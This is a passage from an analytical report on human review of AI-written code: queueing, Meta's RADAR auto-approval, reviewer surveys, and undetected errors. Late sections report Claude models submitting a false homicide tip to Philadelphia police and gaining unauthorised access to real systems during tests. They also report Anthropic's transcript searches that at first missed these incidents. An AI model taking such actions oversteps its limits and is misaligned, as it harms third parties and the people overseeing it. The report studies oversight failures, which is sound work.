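| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

We would expect these longer waits if reviewers were short of time. Waits can grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, if a reviewer who is busy half the time receives 20% more pull requests, the average wait grows by 50%, because more requests arrive while the reviewer is still working on another.

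Larger pull requests explain little of the 58.5% rise in active review time. Lines of code grew only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so the average pull request became about 6% longer. Earlier research by Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code, which is still far less than the rise in review time.

Poorer drafts probably explain more of it. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of code needed revisions after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. Each round of revisions can add to active review time, even when the reviewer is only waiting for the author.

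Estimates of staff time suggest that much of the increase was waiting of this kind. According to Woodruff, review labour rose by 43.4% and coding labour fell by 22.7%. There were 35.7% more pull requests, so if reviewers had worked 58.5% longer on each one, review labour would have risen by about 115%. A rise of 43.4% is only about 6% more labour per pull request, roughly in line with the extra length. This calculation is rough because it combines separate estimates, but it gives little sign that reviewers spent much longer thinking about each change.

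Other changes may have lengthened reviews too. One engineer told the researchers that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which then required senior approval for such code. And 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. People may feel obliged to check these tools' comments, as reviewers did in Meta's trial of AI-written fixes.

Two days before publishing this summary, Woodruff had argued that most teams approve AI-written code without really reading it. He changed his mind after seeing the new results. Reviewers wrote more comments, bug reports did not rise, and finished work grew much less than code did. He takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching bad changes and sending them back. That is plausible, but finished work would also grow less than code if AI wrote longer code for the same task, or if programmers abandoned more of what they started. He also points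 out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

### Whether hiring would add review capacity

According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If reviewers need that knowledge, a new employee can't do much to shorten the review queue before learning the relevant part of the system. In that case, the apparent shortage of time is partly a shortage of people with enough judgment.

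Suppose a reviewer who knows the code has a ceiling of 80% and a τ of 10 minutes, while a newcomer has a ceiling of 50% and a τ of 20 minutes. In a 20-minute review, the experienced reviewer would catch about 69% of the flaws and the newcomer about 32%. Hiring newcomers would shorten the queue but let more flaws through.

Habit and company rules also determine who reviews what, so the 82.8% figure doesn't prove that nobody else could have done those reviews. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whose project allowed only one approver, a senior engineer who could review the junior's work about once a week. Letting a second experienced person approve changes might have helped immediately.

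New staff could also take over other work from the people who know the code. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI on employment, so their data are not a good test of this idea. Companies seem to have moved existing engineers from coding to review instead. To find out how soon hiring helps with review, a company could give new employees changes with planted flaws every month and see when they catch nearly as large a share of them as their colleagues do.

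According to Woodruff, the November version also projects that software output would be 57.8% higher by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% higher if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that figures like these will lead companies to approve changes with less scrutiny. Approval times would then fall just as they would if review had improved, so no one could tell from the records which had happened.

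### Much more code than released software

Stages other than review also limit what companies get from AI-written code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

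| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These gains are much larger than the ones at Jellyfish's customers, partly because a firm's average includes people who rarely use the tools.

Most of the gap between the growth in lines of code and the growth in releases arises before review begins. Either each pull request contained far more code than before, or much of the new code never reached a pull request. Review may explain some of the remaining gap, between 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases. But a release can also contain more changes than before, and someone still has to decide that it is worth publishing.

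Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights, is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by about 21%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. So after the first doubling, AI can raise output much further only by reducing the need for human effort. The model does not show whether people are the bottleneck because they lack time or because they lack judgment, since either would limit output.

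Some of the limits may lie outside software companies. The number of new apps rose moderately across four major marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### A company where AI took over much of the review

A company with too much code to review can also have people read less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output approached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

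The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The table applies the reported shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
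| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, the company had more than five times as much code to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had time for only a fixed number of thorough reviews and approved the rest quickly. The pattern is not conclusive, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems.

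By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. After the goal was announced, pull requests with this label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, so poorer drafts are a less convincing explanation for the delay here than at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study.

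The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, even though people examined less of the code. He and colleagues take this and other measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The human reviews the company gave up may have caught few serious flaws, or AI reviewers may have caught the same flaws.

The data on bug fixes are less reassuring. With the level of AI use in April 2026, developers' bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while their pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code, because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is weak evidence that the new code was not the main source of the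 bugs.

Code can also get worse without giving anyone a reason to revert it. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of 441 software projects, measured how hard code was to follow after projects adopted agents. In the group where the researchers could compare projects with and without written instructions for their AI tools, a standard complexity score rose by 27% in projects with instructions and by 53% in those without. More disciplined teams may be more likely to write such instructions, which could explain part of the gap. More complex code takes later reviewers longer to understand, and some may never understand it well enough to judge it.

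### Changes that Meta approves without a human reader

Meta has developed detailed rules for deciding which changes people don't need to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs (Meta's name for pull requests) per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that the number of significant lines in each diff that people merged rose by 106%. These figures imply roughly three times as much code per developer. Meanwhile, the share of diffs that reviewers reached within 24 hours was falling.

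Meta's answer is RADAR, or Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. A diff from one of the company's AI coding tools has to pass several checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls, and tools without a good record. Each set of instructions for Meta's main AI coding tool needs 60 days without a production incident, as well as few reverts and few rejections by people.
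2. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score ranks diffs by how likely they are to cause harm, mainly production incidents. Instructions with a strong safety record can use RADAR for the safest 50% of diffs, and other AI sources for the safest 20%.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It has to classify every change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and find no sign of risk.
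4. The approved diff waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges automatically.

If a diff fails any check, it goes to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for code that people submit, and only the safest 5% of those diffs qualify. If a diff qualifies, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, or skip human review if it passes further checks. Some simple automated edits need no separate AI review, because Meta has already vetted the rule that produces them. Departments can set their own limits. One has effectively switched off the risk score for AI-written diffs and relies on the AI reviewer.

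By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Programmers reverted RADAR diffs at a third of the rate of other diffs, and RADAR diffs caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

These rates would probably look good even if the AI reviewer never caught a flaw, because only the safest diffs qualify. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100,000 diffs cause 100 incidents. The 10,000 flagged diffs would cause 60 of them and the other 90,000 would cause 40, so a flagged diff would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR's usual limits are much stricter, and its other rules remove other risky diffs, so selection alone could plausibly produce a fiftyfold difference.

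Meta's method of calculating the incident and revert rates may also favour RADAR. It divides by all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that RADAR did not merge. If none of those unmerged diffs entered the product, they could not have caused an incident. RADAR's incident rate per merged diff would then be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs, and its revert rate would be just over half of theirs.

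A footnote offers more direct evidence. Experts examined the incidents and apparently did not think a human reviewer would have caught any of them. Hindsight usually makes flaws look easier to catch, which strengthens this result. But the experts examined only incidents that Meta had noticed and traced to a particular diff, and human reviewers also find flaws that never cause an incident.

Meta later raised the limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable, but they give only overall rates. Separate rates for the newly eligible diffs would be much more informative, especially if Meta compared them with the rates for similar diffs that people had reviewed before the change.

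The best comparison would randomly send half of the diffs that qualify for RADAR to people. Because incidents are rare, it would need a very large number of diffs. If one in 10,000 of these diffs caused an incident after human review, Meta would need about 235,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR could approve that many in about a month at its peak rate, but few other companies produce nearly enough code. Planting flaws in qualifying diffs and giving them to both people and the AI reviewer would require far fewer diffs.

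Even if RADAR reviews code no better than people do, it may help them review the diffs it flags. In the example, those diffs cause incidents at six times the average rate, and people tend to miss a smaller share of flaws when flaws are more common. Reviewers would also have more time for each risky diff. Adams and colleagues did not measure whether Meta's reviewers now catch more flaws.

RADAR could also make it harder to find qualified reviewers later. People learn about code by reviewing it, and reviewers mostly work on code they already know. If AI reviews most changes, fewer people may learn enough to judge the risky ones. Adams and colleagues think Meta currently gains more than it loses, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. But they expect this could change as RADAR covers more code.

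### Errors that nobody noticed

A missing security check may not appear in a company's records for years, until an attacker finds it. Woodruff notes that the Jellyfish data contain bug reports but no production incidents. Demirer and colleagues can infer software quality only from evidence such as ratings and downloads.

The revert rate can therefore stay the same while the catch rate falls sharply. Suppose a company submits 1,000 pull requests, 100 of them flawed, and reviewers catch 60 of the flaws. If programmers later notice and revert a quarter of the other 40, the company records 10 reverts, or 1% of its pull requests. The company then adopts a better AI system and submits 2,000 pull requests, again with 100 flawed. Reviewers now catch only 20 of the flaws, and programmers revert a quarter of the other 80. The 20 reverts are still 1% of pull requests, but the catch rate has fallen from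 60% to 20% and twice as many flaws have reached the product.

A company could look for errors that nobody noticed by having experienced programmers review a random sample of merged pull requests again, without a time limit. Sampling separately from changes that received human comments, changes that were approved without comment and changes that no human reviewed would show how many flaws got through in each group. The original reviewers could also take plenty of time to reread some of the changes they had approved, both flawed and sound. This would help show whether they had missed flaws through lack of time or effort or through poor judgment.

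## What reviewers report, and cases in which review failed

Company records show how long changes wait and how long reviews take, but not what reviewers find difficult. To find out, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others there for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Most interviewees had unusually heavy review loads. The survey went to randomly selected people who had recently commented on code, and the typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

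In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI tools now remove enough small mistakes that they can concentrate on whether a change is a good idea. Others had so much to read that they had to pick what to focus on. Reviewers in either situation would agree with the survey statement, so the 71% figure doesn't show which limit is behind the shift.

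### The burdens that developers named

The table sorts the main complaints into three kinds. The last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

| Kind | What reviewers encountered | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Pull requests that were too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Volume | Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
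| Volume | A less thorough review than they wanted to do | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Missing context | Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Missing context | Descriptions without the context they needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Missing context | Authors who could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Poor quality | Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Poor quality | Code that broke the project's conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |
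| Poor quality | Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Complaints about volume have grown most clearly. Among respondents, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the number of reviews, and 22% said easier. The results on context are mixed: written descriptions seem to have improved, perhaps because AI now writes them, but authors more often can't explain their own code. One interviewee said that when authors are asked about a choice, they reply that the AI did it and they left it like that. The reviewer then has to work out the reason alone.

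The figure for subtly incorrect code is the hardest to interpret, because reviewers can report only the errors they noticed. A reviewer who missed every subtle error would report none. Reviewers do notice when a pull request is too large, so the survey probably overstates the importance of volume relative to judgment.

Only 9% of the 28,130 people who received the survey answered it, and 6% finished it. Frustrated reviewers may have been keener to respond, or the busiest may not have had time, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The questions about change went to far fewer people, and the 71% figure is based on 322 answers.

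Interviewees said that the same mistakes kept returning and that authors handled their comments badly, but survey respondents more often said these problems had become rarer. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers with heavy review loads may encounter such problems more often. Studies that interview only the busiest reviewers could therefore overstate how common the problems are.

### What reviewers think would help

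Among respondents whom the survey asked about the effects of using AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used AI more did not find it easier to keep up, and those who had ever used it for review had slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

This doesn't mean that AI slows reviewers down, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it, and AI could speed up every review while colleagues submit even more code. Among respondents, 54% found at least half the time that AI comments had missed an important issue, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI.

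Newman and colleagues also asked which other measures had helped most. Assigning more people or hours to review did fairly badly. About 31% of respondents had used it or seen it used, but only 11% of respondents, roughly a third of that group, put it among the two most helpful. Among those who had used or seen the other measures, about two thirds put asking authors to review their own work first in their top two, and about seven in ten put giving reviewers more context about the author's intent there.

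Extra hours ranked below clear explanations, but this isn't evidence that judgment is the main problem, because a clear explanation also saves reviewers the time of reconstructing it themselves. The ranking suggests that reviewers spend many of their hours on work that authors could have done with less effort. In answers to a separate question about how people managed their own attention, allocating more time to review came roughly level with being selective about what to read. All of these results are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether reviewers caught more flaws.

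### Code that reviewers do not understand

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in mid-2025. These developers complained about volume too, partly because they felt they had to reread all the code whenever an agent fixed something. They also described feeling distant from code they had not written. One spent a long time working out where to make a change as small as adjusting a font size, but did eventually understand the code. In the formula for the catch rate, this kind of distance raises τ without changing the ceiling.

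In other accounts, reviewers were limited by what they knew. A developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to not being qualified to judge Go code. Another said that they usually have to trust the model when it uses a library they don't know. More review time would help such reviewers only if they spent it learning the language or the library.

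Several developers reviewed the agent's plan closely and assumed that the agent had followed it. A plan is much shorter than the code, but reading it can't show where the agent departed from it. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Comparing answers helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and in Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers of scientific papers repeated each other far more than human reviewers did.

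Interviewees told Newman and colleagues about errors that passed the tests and that only someone who knew the wider system would recognise. In one example, an AI-written fix solved the reported problem but would have disrupted the way people usually view their mail. The team realised this only after merging the code. Interviewees thought such errors were more likely when the author was a junior engineer or came from another team. Such authors are also less able to warn the reviewer.

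### Checks that people skip

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake and colleagues asked eight students and four working professionals to recall times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. Participants gave three main reasons: they were in a hurry, the task didn't matter much, or the AI had done well so far. Some had skipped checks deliberately, while others realised only later that they had, and one said that when very busy they might not notice at all.

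A reviewer who reports being in a hurry may have lacked time or may have chosen to rush that task. An interviewer could ask what the reviewer would have done with another hour. A reviewer who would have reread the code was short of time, while one who would have started another task was holding back effort. One who would have stared at the same code without knowing what to look for lacked the understanding to judge it.

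Several users checked more carefully after the AI had visibly failed. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". This effect may not last. In the researchers' later experiment with programmers, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. This comparison is weak evidence because it included only 18 people.

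A lack of effort can also come from how an organisation sets up the job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months through weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on the assistant's behaviour.

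The tutors found this workload manageable. They mainly complained that the task was repetitive and that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions only once using the comments. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and another eventually did not want to read any more.

The quota kept the tutors' workload manageable by leaving most of the material unread. If all eight tutors met the minimum for 12 weeks without overlap, they read 480 conversations, or about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions that took place.

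Faas and colleagues later added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, and the tutors valued being able to pick more interesting ones. This may well have kept them more attentive, but it also meant that the conversations they reviewed weren't a random sample.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for how much help the assistant should give. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. More time or more knowledge of statistics would not have settled this, because the standard itself was missing. A catch rate also has no clear meaning without one.

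### How much people know about their own misses

Reviewers usually know when they lack time but often don't realize when they lack judgment. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 36 programmers handled 71 tasks in which the agent's code contained a hidden defect, and they failed to fix the defect in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

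In 29 of the 43 failures, participants had run only the required check or generic ones, such as repeating an example they had already been given. In five, they tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, and in four they noticed the defect but failed to repair it. These programmers were confident, so many would presumably have said, if asked, that nothing limited their review.

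Participants decided for themselves when a solution was good enough, so lack of time probably explains few of these failures. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not fix the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair. Skill also seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

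People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed another. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they fixed the defect. Finding a defect may have made them feel thorough, so the rating is not a clean measure of effort. Still, it makes sense to believe reviewers who say they rushed or skipped a check, and to put much less weight on their confidence that they missed nothing.

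### Invented court citations

Failures provide evidence that doesn't depend on what reviewers noticed. The best-known ones come from the courts, where lawyers have cited cases that an AI invented. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court decisions about AI-invented material. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and cited only real cases.

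Lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking citations, because anyone with access to a legal database can look one up in a minute or so. Checking 20 would take less than half an hour, a small part of the work of writing a brief. It also takes little legal skill to see that a case is missing. Most of these failures therefore look like a lack of effort, or a mistaken belief that the check was unnecessary.

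In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a court filing. The lawyer who signed it had not read the cases it cited and relied on a colleague. The colleague had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it was. He had evidence of the error but misread it, much as some of the programmers did.

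Looking up a case shows only whether it exists. To find out whether a real case supports the argument, someone has to read and understand the judgment, and a busy or inexperienced lawyer could easily get this wrong.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned where the tip came from only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

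In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Mitchell (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened, though part of such a delay could also come from a company being slow to report a problem it knows about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

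Fortune's article does not say whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the record of the session before the discovery, so the case doesn't prove a failure of coverage. That is still the most likely explanation, because someone who read that a model had offered information to a murder investigation would not need special expertise to see the problem. The police found the tip itself in their records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

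Anthropic's other searches that summer show how much of this material people never read. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The earliest incidents Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, but it began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July.

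Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident from January. Nobody had misjudged these transcripts, because the scan had not included them.

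Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one flagged transcript per minute would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At this scale, people can check only what software selects, so the result depends on whether the software searches for the right signs.

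### Why published failures are mostly easy to prove

An error becomes a public case only if someone notices it, can show that it is an error and has a reason to say so. Invented citations meet all three conditions because opposing lawyers want to find them, a database search shows whether a citation is real, and judges often describe the episode in a public decision. The false tip had a date and a form, and its recipient had its own copy. Anthropic's large search also began with signs that software can match, such as web addresses.

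Errors of judgment are much less likely to become public. If an AI misdescribes a real precedent and the lawyer accepts the description, the other side may argue for a different reading. The court may then reject the lawyer's argument without anyone finding out that an AI was involved. A poor design decision in a program may cause years of extra work, and engineers may still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

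Suppose that AI-assisted court filings contain 100 invented cases and 300 serious misdescriptions of real ones. If opponents and judges expose 80% of the inventions but only 5% of the misdescriptions, the public record will contain 80 invented cases and 15 misdescriptions. Invented cases would make up 84% of the published errors but only 25% of all errors. A law firm that relied on the published errors might conclude that its lawyers only needed to confirm that each cited case exists, although that check would miss three quarters of the errors.
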